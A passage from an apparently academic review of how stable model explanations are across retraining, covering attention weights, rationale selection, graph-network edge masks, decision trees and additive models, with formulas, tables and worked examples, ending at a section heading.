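When a model learns its concepts during training, those concepts depend on the random seed. This applies to ProtoT's prototypes and to the directions that sparse autoencoders extract from trained networks. For images, part annotations can guide which concepts a model learns without fixing them completely. In Carretero and colleagues' comparison, LucidPPN, which is trained with masks that outline body parts, had the prototypes that stayed most consistently on one part. Such masks could make it more likely that every run has a prototype for the beak, but the beak's weight in the species prediction could still vary between runs.

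## Retraining models that select or weight parts of the input

Explanations that point to parts of a text are easier to compare across runs than prototypes, because the words in the text stay the same and don't have to be matched first. Most of the evidence on text models goes back to a 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

### Different weights, the same output

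The models in the dispute read a text with a bidirectional LSTM, a network that goes through the words forwards and backwards and gives each one a vector h_t that also reflects its neighbours. An attention layer then assigns each word a weight α_t. The weights add up to one, and the model computes

output = σ( Σ_t α_t s_t ), with s_t = θ · h_t

Here θ is a learned list of numbers, s_t is the resulting score of word t, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the weighted average into a probability. The attention weights are the built-in explanation.

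Very different weights can produce the same average score. Suppose three words score −6, −4 and −2. Putting all the weight on the middle word gives an average of −4, and so does splitting it equally between the other two. The output is 0.02 both times, although the two explanations share no words. Longer texts allow even more combinations of weights with the same average. Film reviews in the IMDb collection average 179 words, and their weights must meet only two conditions, which are to add up to one and to keep the average score the same. That leaves 177 independent directions in which the weights can change, as long as none becomes negative.

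Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, searched for such alternatives in trained models. For each text, they changed only the attention weights, looking for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the output almost unchanged. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 with either. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction, and that standard attention should not count as an explanation.

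They also compared attention with post-hoc measures of importance, such as how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word. On IMDb, the average rank correlation was 0.37 for the LSTM, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. It was about 0.65 for a simpler model whose word vectors do not reflect the neighbouring words. The LSTM's correlation is probably lower because its vector for each word also contains information about the surrounding words, so a weight on one word passes on that information too.

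### Eight seeds as a baseline

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, whereas a real model must compute the weights for all texts with one set of parameters. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that nobody had measured how much attention normally varies, so it was hard to tell how unusual the alternatives were.

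Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model with eight different seeds and used Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the attention weights for each text. The weights were surprisingly stable on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review sentences averaging 19 words. They also discuss a dataset of hospital discharge summaries averaging 1,858 words, which the model classifies by whether the patient has diabetes. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much that they called them relatively arbitrary. Jain and Wallace's very different weights for those patients were less striking than they had seemed, because a new seed could also change the weights a great deal.

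The contrast between the two classes may arise because a summary of a diabetic patient probably names the disease or a drug for it, which gives every run an obvious word to focus on, whereas no single word shows that a patient does not have diabetes. Wiegreffe and Pinter did not test this explanation.

Attention was not more stable where it mattered more for accuracy. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced the model to weight all words equally, its F1 score fell only from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, where attention was similar across seeds. On the diabetes data, where attention varied across seeds for one class, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, the largest drop among their six datasets.

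Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original with different attention. They succeeded, but the models' attention weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had chosen separately for each text. To test how informative the weights were, they used them in a simple network that processes each word in isolation. The table gives that network's F1 scores.

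| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On SST and IMDb, the weights of the models trained to differ were less useful than equal weights, which made them poor alternatives to the original explanation. On the anaemia data, which also consist of discharge summaries, they were just as useful. The same test would help interpret the variation across the eight ordinary seeds. If the weights from every seed helped the simple network equally, the data would support several good explanations. If some helped much less, part of the variation would be noise.

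### Which words stay on the list

Madhyastha and Jain (2019) made retraining their main subject in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*. They used largely the same datasets and, for each, trained ten models with different seeds, using both LSTMs and convolutional networks. For each text, they listed the 20% of words with the highest attention in each run and compared the lists by Jaccard distance. They report that, on average, 40–60% of the most important words differed between seeds. In one of their examples, two networks confidently gave a text the same correct label while attending to completely different words.

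What the 40–60% figure means depends on the measure. If it is a Jaccard distance, two lists of equal length share between 57% and 75% of their words. If it is the share of each list that changes, the lists share 40–60%. Random lists of this length would share 20%, for a Jaccard distance of 89%. Either way, lists from different seeds overlap much more than random ones, but a user who read the list from one run would find many of its words missing from the next. The realistic level of chance overlap is probably above 20%, because words such as "the" rarely receive much attention in any run.

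The runs were not all equally accurate. For the convolutional networks, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds ranged from 0.23 percentage points on news articles to 2.65 on tweets about drug side effects. Madhyastha and Jain also did not limit the comparison to runs that gave a text the same label. Some of the variation in attention may therefore accompany differences in prediction, especially on the diabetes data, where attention varied most between seeds. The networks averaged 87.4% accuracy on that dataset, not far above the 80.2% that a model would get by never diagnosing diabetes.

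Madhyastha and Jain saw similar patterns on three datasets with 100 seeds, so the effect does not seem to be an accident of ten particular seeds. Explanations from two post-hoc methods, one based on gradients and one that fits a simple model around each text, also varied in much the same way on these networks, so the effect does not come from the attention layer alone.

### Averaging weights during training

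Madhyastha and Jain reduced the variation by changing how the networks learn. Their method keeps a running average of all the network's parameters, W_avg, and updates it after every batch of training examples:

W_avg ← W_avg + (W − W_avg) / (n + 1)

Here W is the current set of parameters and n is the number of batches so far. At the end of each pass through the data, the program replaces W with the average and continues from there. A second version updates the average only when a training step is larger than recent steps. Both versions prevent a few unusual batches from moving the network far.

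The standard deviation of accuracy across seeds fell by 72% on average for the convolutional networks. Attention also became more stable. The average relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another, fell by about 60% in one of the comparisons. More evenly spread attention could explain part of that fall, but the Jaccard distance between the top lists also fell.

Averaging reduced accuracy only slightly on most datasets and improved it on several. The exception was diabetes, where the convolutional networks fell from 87.4% to 85.9%, losing 1.5 points of their seven-point lead over a model that never diagnoses the disease. The LSTMs stayed at 87.7% on the same dataset.

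A more stable explanation is not necessarily a better one. Averaging could lead every run to give weight to the same useful words, or it could keep the runs close to a shared bias, such as favouring words whose vectors stood out from the start, since all the networks began with the same pretrained word vectors. Passing the averaged models' attention to Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple network would help distinguish these possibilities.

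### Choosing one sentence before predicting

An attention layer usually gives every word some weight, but other models discard most of the text before they predict. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a model that bases each answer on a single sentence. It pairs the question or claim with each sentence of a document, and also with no sentence, and the language model BERT predicts an answer from each pair. The final answer is the one predicted with the highest confidence, and the sentence in its pair is the explanation, or rationale. The rationale does not show which words in the sentence mattered.

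Training needs only the correct answers. If c_i is the model's confidence in its answer from sentence i and l_i is the loss of that answer, the model minimises

Σ_i w_i l_i, with w_i = exp(c_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(c_j / τ)

where τ controls how sharply the weights favour the most confident answer. The model can lower this sum by becoming more confident about sentences that lead to correct answers. But a sentence that happens to receive high confidence early on also has the most influence on further training, so an early preference can reinforce itself. Glockner and colleagues suspect that an unlucky random start can make the model settle on arbitrary features too quickly.

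They trained each version with three seeds. They also trained versions using human annotations of the correct rationale. The table gives means and standard deviations for three datasets: FEVER, where the task is to decide whether a document supports a claim; MultiRC, where the task is to decide whether an answer to a question is correct; and a set of film reviews. Precision is the share of chosen sentences that belong to an annotated rationale.

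| Dataset | Training | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | answers only | 90.1 ± 0.8 | 80.0 ± 4.3 |
| FEVER | answers and rationales | 90.7 ± 0.7 | 92.3 ± 0.1 |
| MultiRC | answers only | 66.8 ± 3.8 | 34.6 ± 24.5 |
| MultiRC | answers and rationales | 69.1 ± 1.3 | 74.3 ± 1.1 |
| Film reviews | answers only | 60.6 ± 7.4 | 50.1 ± 13.1 |
| Film reviews | answers and rationales | 85.8 ± 3.5 | 86.9 ± 2.5 |

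The means and spreads for MultiRC without annotated rationales are consistent with two similar runs and one failed run. Two runs could have had an accuracy of about 69.5% and a precision of about 52%, and the third an accuracy of 61% and a precision of almost zero. The third run may have learned to answer from the question alone, which is possible with this model. In such a case, the lower accuracy is a sign that the explanation has changed, and a researcher who required equal accuracy would discard the run before comparing rationales.

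Accuracy was a poorer guide on FEVER. Human annotations reduced the spread in precision from 4.3 points to 0.1, while the spread in accuracy hardly changed. Nearly every claim in FEVER has one annotated rationale, usually a single sentence, so precision sets a rough lower limit on agreement between runs. Two runs that each choose the annotated sentence 80% of the time must choose the same sentence for at least 60% of claims. At 92.3% precision, the minimum is about 85%. This limit does not apply to MultiRC, because its rationales always contain several sentences and two runs can each choose a different correct one.

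The same can happen on FEVER when a document gives the same information twice. One claim is that the actress Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence in the document states this directly, and another explains how the first three marriages and the last one ended. Either sentence is enough to support the claim, so if a model may use only one, retraining it with a new seed could change which one it selects without making the explanation any less correct.

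### How a graph network masks its input

The most systematic seed experiments concern graph neural networks, which classify objects made up of nodes and the edges between them. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. The network gives every atom a vector and repeatedly updates it with information from neighbouring atoms, a process called message passing.

A self-interpretable graph network also scores its edges. In the usual design, a small network takes the vectors h_i and h_j of two connected atoms and computes

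m_ij = σ( MLP(h_i, h_j) )

where MLP stands for the small network and m_ij lies between 0 and 1. Together these scores form the edge mask. The model multiplies each edge by its score, passes messages through the masked graph, and predicts the label from the result. A chemist can read the mask as a map of the bonds that mattered.

A mask that keeps every bond at full strength would be useless to the chemist, so many of these models pay a penalty for large masks. In the simplest version, called SMGNN, the training loss is

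loss = classification error + β · (sum of the edge scores / number of edges)

The constant β sets the penalty for keeping an edge. GSAT, another model, instead pulls the scores towards a fixed probability, so a score should move away from it only when this improves the prediction. GAT uses attention and has no such penalty. CAL is designed to separate causes from coincidences, but its final prediction uses the full graph, so its mask is a less complete account of what the prediction depends on.

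### Ten seeds of edge masks

In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) investigated why models of this kind give different explanations when only the random seed changes. They trained ten models per method and dataset and compared their explanations using the structural Hamming distance, which counts the edges on which two explanations differ. The datasets were three collections of molecules and BA-2Motifs, a set of artificial graphs that each contain one of two small planted patterns. The researchers attribute the inconsistency mainly to redundancy, meaning edges that a mask keeps although the prediction does not need them.

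*Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) ran GNNExplainer, a popular post-hoc explainer, five times and compared the six most important edges from each run. The average distance between these lists was 4.39. If the distance counts edges that appear on only one of the two lists, as it usually does, the lists shared about 3.8 of their six edges. The randomness in this experiment came from the explainer, not from training the model.

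*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (Tai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses the ten-seed models and compares their masks with the edges that determine the label. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen important edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so 50% is chance level. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AUC for two of the molecule datasets, Benzene and Mutagenicity, and the average edge score for Mutagenicity. In Benzene the models predict whether a molecule contains a benzene ring, and in Mutagenicity they predict whether it causes genetic mutations.

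| Method | AUC on Benzene (%) | AUC on Mutagenicity (%) | Average edge score on Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 83.5 ± 2.2 | 91.7 ± 6.0 | 0.89 |
| CAL | 77.6 ± 3.1 | 96.4 ± 1.4 | 0.73 |
| SMGNN | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 98.1 ± 0.4 | about 0.20 |
| GSAT | 90.7 ± 0.9 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 0.44 |

These spreads limit where the runs can disagree, though they do not measure agreement directly. Two masks with an AUC of 99% must both rank the important edges above nearly all the unimportant ones, so they can differ freely only in how they order the edges within each group. At 84%, many important edges rank below unimportant ones, and two runs may misplace different edges.

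Such differences can occur even when accuracy barely changes. On Mutagenicity, GAT's accuracy varied by only 0.8 percentage points across seeds, while its AUC varied by 6.0. GAT also kept most of every molecule, with an average score of 0.89. SMGNN and GSAT, which penalise the mask, had much smaller AUC spreads on this dataset. The pattern is weaker on Benzene, where SMGNN varied slightly more than GAT despite penalising the mask.

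On BA-2Motifs, by contrast, accuracy varied between runs but the explanations hardly did. GAT's mean accuracy was 97.1% with a standard deviation of 8.7 points, which fits nine runs at 100% and one at 71%. Its explanation AUC was 99.3% with a standard deviation of 0.35. Among ten runs, none can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so even the inaccurate run ranked the edges almost perfectly. It seems to have selected the right part of the graph but misclassified it. When Tai, Liu and colleagues cleaned up the masks and briefly retrained only the classifier, all ten runs reached 100% accuracy.

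### Why a loose mask varies

A weak penalty leaves the scores of unneeded edges almost undetermined. Once the mask contains the benzene ring, adding a distant bond barely changes the prediction. If the penalty weight β is close to zero, adding the bond barely changes the loss either, so whether it stays can depend on the random seed. The weights of two highly correlated measurements are poorly determined for the same reason.

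Suppose a molecule has 20 bonds, six of which form a ring. Two training runs both keep the ring, and each also keeps eight of the other 14 bonds at random. On average, the runs share between four and five of these extra bonds, and their explanations differ on about 6.9 bonds. If a stronger penalty leaves each run only one extra bond, they differ on about 1.9 on average. If both keep just the ring, the explanations are identical. Both runs identify the ring in all three cases, but in the first a chemist would also see many bonds that another seed would have omitted.

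Using a stronger penalty is difficult. Tai, Liu and colleagues summarise two reasons the 2025 study gave for the penalty ending up too weak. A single β has to suit both molecules with few relevant bonds and those with many. Researchers also usually choose β by validation accuracy, which gives them little reason to remove harmless extra edges and a strong reason to keep necessary ones.

Redundant explanations can also pass a common test of faithfulness, which checks whether the model makes the same prediction when it receives only the explanation. On Mutagenicity, GAT's prediction changed in 0.37% of cases. Few changes are expected when the mask's average score is 0.89, because the model still receives most of the molecule.

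The argument that redundancy is the root cause is strongest on data like these, where a known pattern determines the label. Penalising extra edges then pushes every run towards that pattern. If either of two patterns were enough, as in the document about Joan Crawford, a strict penalty would favour keeping only one, and the seed might determine which. Shrinking the mask could then make runs disagree more.

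### Averaging masks over several models

Averaging masks across runs can suppress redundant edges, because these edges differ between runs. Tai and colleagues' explanation ensemble trains several models with different seeds and combines their masks. With five models, an important bond that scores 0.9 in every model averages 0.9, while a redundant bond that scores 0.9 in two models and 0.1 in the other three averages 0.42. If each run independently keeps a given redundant bond with probability one half, all five runs keep it only about 3% of the time.

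Tai and colleagues conclude that the ensemble reduces the damage from redundancy but does not remove its cause. It cannot correct an error shared by every model. For example, an irrelevant bond that always accompanies the ring may score high in all five runs. Predictions from the combined masks also varied less than those from single models. On BA-2Motifs, CAL's accuracy averaged 91.9% (standard deviation 11.7 points) for single models and 98.1% (standard deviation 2.1 points) for ensembles of five.

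Running five models instead of one takes about five times the computation. The averaged explanation also doesn't describe any single model's computation, because each model predicts from its own mask. Tai, Zhou and colleagues, in *Consensus-Driven Distillation for Trustworthy Explanations in Self-Interpretable GNNs*, acknowledge that the ensemble is incompatible with faithfulness tests designed for a single explanation. They propose training one model to reproduce the ensemble's consensus, which would make the explanation built-in again and avoid running several models for each prediction. Whether the explanations from two such models would agree depends on how similar the consensus is between sets of seeds.

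### Applying a model to its own explanation

Explanations can be unstable even without retraining. In *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) feed a model its own masked graph and have it compute a second mask. If the first mask contained everything the model relied on, the second should look the same, but it often drops edges that the first one kept or adds new ones.

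This test changes the input to a single model, so it does not show whether a retrained model would give the same explanation. But self-inconsistency and instability between seeds affect similar edges. Self-inconsistency occurs mainly on edges labelled unimportant, so Tai and colleagues connected it with the redundancy they had found between seeds.

Tai, Liu and colleagues trace the changes to message passing. Masking weakens some edges, so the atoms receive different information from their neighbours the second time. This changes the atoms' vectors and therefore the edge scores that depend on them. Important edges nevertheless keep their scores, and they propose that this is because the model learns a lasting signal for or against keeping some edges. The scores of edges without a signal depend largely on their surroundings. They infer these groups from how the scores behave and do not claim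 to have proved the cause.

They tested the idea by training SMGNN on BA-2Motifs with different values of β. With a weak penalty, changes in the scores of unimportant edges tended to accompany changes in the neighbouring edges, while important edges remained largely stable. As β rose, the important edges also became more sensitive to their surroundings. Accuracy was about 95–97% at the lower values, but it fell to about 93% at β = 0.5 and to 81% at β = 1. By then the penalty was suppressing evidence that the model needed. (Too strong a penalty can also produce explanations that are unrelated to the prediction.)

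A model trained to reproduce its own mask can do so by keeping nearly every edge, which makes the mask uninformative. When Tai, Liu and colleagues applied this method to GAT on Mutagenicity, the average edge score rose from 0.89 to 0.9999. A mask that keeps everything leaves the graph unchanged, so the second mask matches the first. Accuracy stayed at about 93–94%, but AUC fell from 91.7% to 81.8%. Adding a size penalty solved the problem, raising AUC to 98.3% and lowering the average score to about 0.10, although accuracy fell to 91.2%.

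### Removing edges with unsteady scores

Tai, Liu and colleagues use self-inconsistency to clean up masks without retraining the network that produces them. Their method, self-denoising, computes the mask twice and lowers the score of each edge according to how much it changed:

new score = max( 0, (1 − η · |m⁽¹⁾ − m⁽²⁾|) · m⁽¹⁾ )

Here m⁽¹⁾ and m⁽²⁾ are the edge's first and second scores, and η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, a redundant bond that scores 0.80 and then 0.40 gets a corrected score of 0.48. A ring bond that scores 0.70 and then 0.69 stays at about 0.69, so it now ranks above the redundant one.

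AUC improved for all four methods on all four datasets in the main comparison. On Benzene, it rose from 83.5% to 87.4% for GAT and from 84.4% to 88.1% for SMGNN, and the spread across seeds shrank for both. CAL gained only 1.5 points, and its spread did not change. The second pass adds 4–6% to the computation, far less than an ensemble would. But if η is too high, the method also suppresses important edges whose scores are slightly unsteady.

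Applying self-denoising to each model before averaging their masks worked better than averaging alone, so comparing seeds does not reveal every unreliable edge. Self-denoising can also miss unreliable edges, because a model may learn a lasting signal for an edge it does not need. Such an edge keeps its high score on the second pass, and only a model trained from another seed could show that the score was arbitrary.

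## Retraining trees, linear models and additive models

Retraining most of the neural networks described so far with a new seed produces a different model. Training decision trees and regressions usually involves no random numbers, so researchers have to change the data to test whether the explanations stay the same. Some change in the explanation is then reasonable, but a doctor could hardly rely on one that depends on whether a few patients are in the data.

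### How one missing bird changes a tree

The standard algorithm for growing a decision tree is greedy. It tries every available test on the whole dataset, keeps the one that separates the classes best, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. It never reconsiders an earlier choice. A common measure of how mixed a group is, the Gini impurity, is

impurity = 1 − Σ p_k²

where p_k is the share of class k in the group. It is 0 if the group contains one class and 0.5 for an even mix of two. The algorithm picks the test with the lowest average impurity, weighted by group size.

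Suppose an ornithologist wants to tell ten larks from ten pipits using a decision tree with at most two tests. She records whether each bird has a long tail, long wings, a crest and an eye stripe. Only the three short-tailed larks have a crest, and only the two long-winged pipits have an eye stripe.

| Test | Long | Short | Impurity, all 20 birds | Impurity without one lark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
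| Tail | 7 larks, 1 pipit | 3 larks, 9 pipits | 0.313 | 0.327 |
| Wings | 8 larks, 2 pipits | 2 larks, 8 pipits | 0.320 | 0.262 |

With all 20 birds, the tail is narrowly the best first test. The most useful second test is then the crest, which picks out the three short-tailed larks, and the tree gets 19 birds right. Next, she leaves out one lark with a long tail and short wings. The wings become the best first test, the eye stripe becomes the most useful second test, and the new tree gets 18 of the remaining 19 birds right. The two trees are almost equally accurate but share no tests.

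The second test changed because the first one did. Each test is chosen using only the birds that earlier tests send to it, so when two candidates for the first test score almost equally, switching between them can change every test below. Instability therefore depends less on how many cases change than on how close the candidates' scores were.

### How much data a repeatable split needs

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, worked out the chance that a new sample of the same size would reverse such a contest. Let D be the winning test's lead in impurity and s the standard error of that lead. For large samples,

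chance of reversal ≈ Φ( −D / (√2 · s) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because both samples are noisy. A lead of one standard error gives a 24% chance of reversal, and a lead of two gives 8%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so reducing the chance from 24% to 1% takes about eleven times as much data, if the estimated lead is correct.

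That is the chance for a single competing test. Zhou and colleagues add up the chances for all competing tests to get an upper limit on the chance that the split changes. A whole tree is harder to reproduce than a single split. If a tree has 31 splits and each has an independent 99% chance of recurring, the complete structure recurs about 73% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, and then fitted one small tree to imitate it. The forest can label as many artificial cases as the small tree needs, so the supply of training data is almost unlimited. They built 100 such trees from one forest on simple simulated data, generating up to 10,000, 100,000 or a million cases per split. All 100 trees had the same structure only when the limit was a million.

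Real data were no easier. For a depression questionnaire with 88 questions and 836 patients, Zhou and colleagues allowed 500,000 artificial cases per split, and the most common tree, which uses at most five questions per patient, appeared in 86 of 100 repetitions. But all 100 repetitions imitated the same forest, so they do not show whether the tree would change with a different group of patients, which would also change the forest.

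Zhou and colleagues think a tree's structure can be partly accidental if the tree makes the actual predictions and people only want to know how it made them. They require the tree to be reproducible when people use it to learn about the forest it imitates.

### Fifty models from nearly the same data

In *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018) compared trees with other interpretable models on ten public datasets of 208 to 581,012 cases. They ran ten-fold cross-validation five times on each dataset, with new splits each time, which gave 50 models per method. Any two of the 50 shared about nine tenths of their training cases, so the training data changed only slightly between models.

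They recorded which variables each model used as a list of zeros and ones, and correlated the lists for every pair of models. Across the ten datasets, linear models agreed with each other most, decision trees were among the worst, and models made of if-then rules were in between. On a census dataset of 299,285 people, the correlation between linear models was always very close to 1.

The ranking overstates the stability of some of the linear models. Ordinary regression and ridge regression give practically every variable a non-zero coefficient, so any two of them use the same variables however much the coefficients differ. Two regressions could agree perfectly on this measure even if one gives the most weight to the wing and the other to the tail. A rank correlation of the coefficients, which Guidotti and Ruggieri list among their measures, is a stricter test. Agreement is more informative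 for the lasso, a regression whose penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero, and the lasso's agreement was just as high on the census data.

The trees, however, were at a disadvantage because one of the two tree algorithms kept splitting until it could not separate the training cases any further. This produces much larger trees than anyone would show to a judge. Their lower splits change easily because each is based on only a few cases.

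Data preparation also affected how much the models agreed. When the researchers removed the less informative variables before training, the models agreed more about the rest. When they balanced the classes by randomly duplicating or discarding cases, trees and rule lists trained on the census data varied more. Balancing this way adds randomness that a user of the finished tree would not see.

### Choosing a tree for its stability

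A list of variables ignores where a tree places its thresholds. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, compare trees path by path. They describe each path by the range of values it allows for every variable and by the label at its end. For numerical variables, the distance between paths p and q is

d(p, q) = Σ_j ( |u_j(p) − u_j(q)| + |l_j(p) − l_j(q)| ) / (2 · range of j) + λ · [1 if the labels differ]

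Here l_j and u_j are the lowest and highest values of variable j that the path allows, and λ sets the penalty for a different label. Suppose one path is "under 40, low risk" and a second is "under 50, low risk", with ages from 0 to 100. Their distance is 10/200, or 0.05. If the second path is "blood pressure under 120, low risk", with pressures from 80 to 200, the distance is 0.30 for age plus 0.33 for blood pressure, or 0.63. A doctor would also consider the change of variable larger than the change of age threshold.

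To compare whole trees, Bertsimas and Digalakis pair the paths of one tree with those of the other so that the total distance is as small as possible. If one tree has more paths than the other, the weight of each of its paths determines how much that path counts. The order of the tests on a path doesn't affect the distance.

They use the distance to pick the most stable trees from a collection, regardless of which algorithm built them. They have in mind a hospital that retrains its model as records accumulate and does not want to give its doctors a new tree each time. In six medical case studies, including one on blood clots after vein treatment and one on breast tumours, stability improved by 38% on average and predictive power fell by 4.6%.

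That is a considerable loss. If it is relative, a model with a score of 0.85 would drop to about 0.81, outside most of the tolerances that researchers use to define equal accuracy. The average may hide cases where stability did not lower the score, but given these figures, a user cannot count on finding a stable tree among the equally accurate ones.

### Seven identical trees in ten runs

Training can also favour small trees from the start. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) trained recurrent neural networks, which read a series of measurements step by step, and penalised each network according to how many tests a decision tree would need to imitate it. A strong penalty pushes the network towards behaviour that a short tree can describe.

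One test used artificial sequences with 14 yes-or-no inputs, half of them pure noise. The label was positive only when a hidden process was in a certain state and the first input was on. With a strong penalty and ten random starts, seven runs produced trees with exactly the same structure, so at least 21 of the 45 possible pairs were identical. The other three trees shared subtrees and variables with them. On hospital records of patients with sepsis, trees from different starts were also nearly the same, perhaps differing by a few nodes.

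The network still makes the predictions, so these trees are not quite built-in explanations. The tree and the network agreed on 88% of test examples in the artificial task and on 81% to 93% in the real tasks. Two networks with the same tree could therefore behave differently on the remaining cases. The artificial task also had one short rule behind it, which makes the same explanation more likely to recur across retrainings, as a benzene ring does for graph networks.

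### Listing every good tree

If the class of decision trees is small enough, a computer can list every tree that performs nearly as well as the best one, a collection called the Rashomon set, instead of growing one tree at a time. Xin and co-authors published a technique for this in 2022. Bertsimas and Digalakis point out that it does not consider stability.

In the bird example, we can check by hand every tree with at most two tests. We call a tree good if it makes at most one more error than the best tree. With all 20 birds, the best tree makes one error. Every good tree tests either the tail and the crest or the wings and the eye stripe, in either order. No test appears in all of them, so none of the four characteristics is indispensable, but an ornithologist who grew only the first tree would have no reason to suspect this.

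Without the one lark, both of these combinations make a single error, and trees that combine the wings with the crest now also qualify. The greedy algorithm replaced its whole tree when that bird was removed, but the list kept all its combinations and gained one. A list of good trees can be steadier than any single tree because a tree that falls slightly behind the best one stays on the list. Trees near the edge of the tolerance can still enter or leave the list when the data change.

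### How one curve absorbs another's effect

If two variables in an additive model move together, part of one curve can shift to the other, just as weight could shift between the wing and the tail. With curves, however, the shifted part can have any shape. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, express this as follows. If some function h₁ of the first variable is nearly equal to a function h₂ of the second, then for any number Δ

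f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) ≈ [ f₁(x₁) + Δ·h₁(x₁) ] + [ f₂(x₂) − Δ·h₂(x₂) ]

Statisticians call this concurvity. Suppose a model predicts pay from age and years of experience, and almost everyone in the data started work at 20. Experience is then roughly age minus 20. A version in which pay rises by 0.3 units per year of age and 0.2 per year of experience predicts nearly the same pay as one with slopes of 0.8 and −0.3. In the second version, the curve for experience slopes downward, so more experience lowers predicted pay. A bump or a sudden step could also move from one feature's curve to the other's.

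Zhang and colleagues generated artificial data in which the target depends directly on three variables, X₁, X₅ and X₆. Because X₅ was almost exactly the square of X₃, a curve for X₃ could replace it. They trained neural additive models, which use a separate small network to draw each curve, with five seeds per set of inputs. The average prediction error was 0.528 with the three correct variables and 0.539 with X₃ in place of X₅, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.012 and 0.009. Noise in the target alone accounts for an error of 0.5. An analyst would have little reason to reject the version with X₃, although X₃ affects the target only through other variables.

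One remedy is to penalise correlation between the curves' outputs during training. If two inputs are identical, the penalty makes the model rely on one of them, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the choice is arbitrary. They also tested the penalty on data where the target depended on the smaller of two correlated inputs. Increasing the penalty made the curves less correlated, but they remained related non-linearly, so it was still hard to say what each input contributed.

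They consider a single reproducible answer enough for automating decisions, where predictable behaviour is the main requirement. But a single answer can mislead people who want to learn about the data, because it hides the other subsets of variables that would have done as well. They favour giving experts a collection of good models instead.

### One hundred seeds of house-price curves

Neural additive models have a seed, so researchers can retrain them on unchanged data. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, did this 100 times on California house prices, with eight input variables. They compared the neural additive model with their own neural basis model, in which a single network learns 100 basic shapes and each variable's curve is a weighted sum of them:

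f_i(x) = Σ_k a_ik · h_k(x)

All variables share the shapes h_k, and only the weights a_ik are specific to variable i. Radenovic and colleagues centred the curves, computed their standard deviation across the 100 runs, and averaged it over the variables.

| | Neural additive model | Neural basis model |
|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of the curves | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Prediction error | 0.572 ± 0.005 | 0.564 ± 0.001 |
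| Number of parameters | 54,000 | 65,000 |

Sharing the shapes made the curves about five times as stable and slightly improved accuracy. The prediction errors come from ten seeds. The gain in stability probably comes from the sharing itself. Radenovic and colleagues attribute the instability of neural additive models to their having too many parameters, but the neural basis model has more parameters on this dataset.

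The curves add up to the predicted price, so their spread should be on the same scale as the prediction error. The curves differ by 0.99 between models whose predictions are typically off by only 0.57, so the differences must largely cancel out between curves or occur where there are few houses. Radenovic and colleagues found that the curves diverged most where data were sparse. Weighting the spread by the number of houses at each point would therefore give a much smaller figure. Explanations from two runs would probably be fairly similar for an ordinary house, but might not be for an unusual one.

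Stable curves in sparse regions may also be misleading. All the variables are scaled from 0 to 1, so where one variable has few data points, the shared shapes may come mostly from the other variables. Every run then produces a similar curve because of the model's design, not because of evidence about unusual houses. When 100 runs produce widely scattered curves, the reader can at least see that the data do not determine the answer.

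### Steps that every good model contains

For sparse additive models, researchers can calculate the range of good curves without retraining. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* divides each variable into bins and gives the curve one height per bin. This makes the model a logistic regression, so the ellipsoid method applies. Merging neighbouring bins simplifies the model. With five variables and 30 bins in total, there are 2,300 ways to merge down to 27 bins, and the method derives an ellipsoid for each from the original one without another search.

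The importance of a variable is the average absolute height of its curve, weighted by the share of cases in each bin:

importance of j = Σ_k π_jk · |ω_jk|

where π_jk is the share of cases in bin k and ω_jk is the height there. If half the patients are in a bin with height −0.2 and half in a bin with height 0.2, the importance is 0.2. The program then finds the smallest and largest importance that any model in the ellipsoid gives the variable. A variable with a high minimum matters in every good model, and one with a low maximum matters in none.

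Users can also draw random models from the ellipsoid to examine a suspicious step in a curve. Suppose a hospital's risk curve jumps at age 65. If nearly all the sampled curves have the jump, a model must include it to fit these data accurately, but if many are smooth there, a model can be accurate without it. However, the ellipsoid describes a single dataset, so a few unusual patients could cause the jump in every model. Detecting this would require a new sample of patients.

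### Groups of explanations in EvoXplain

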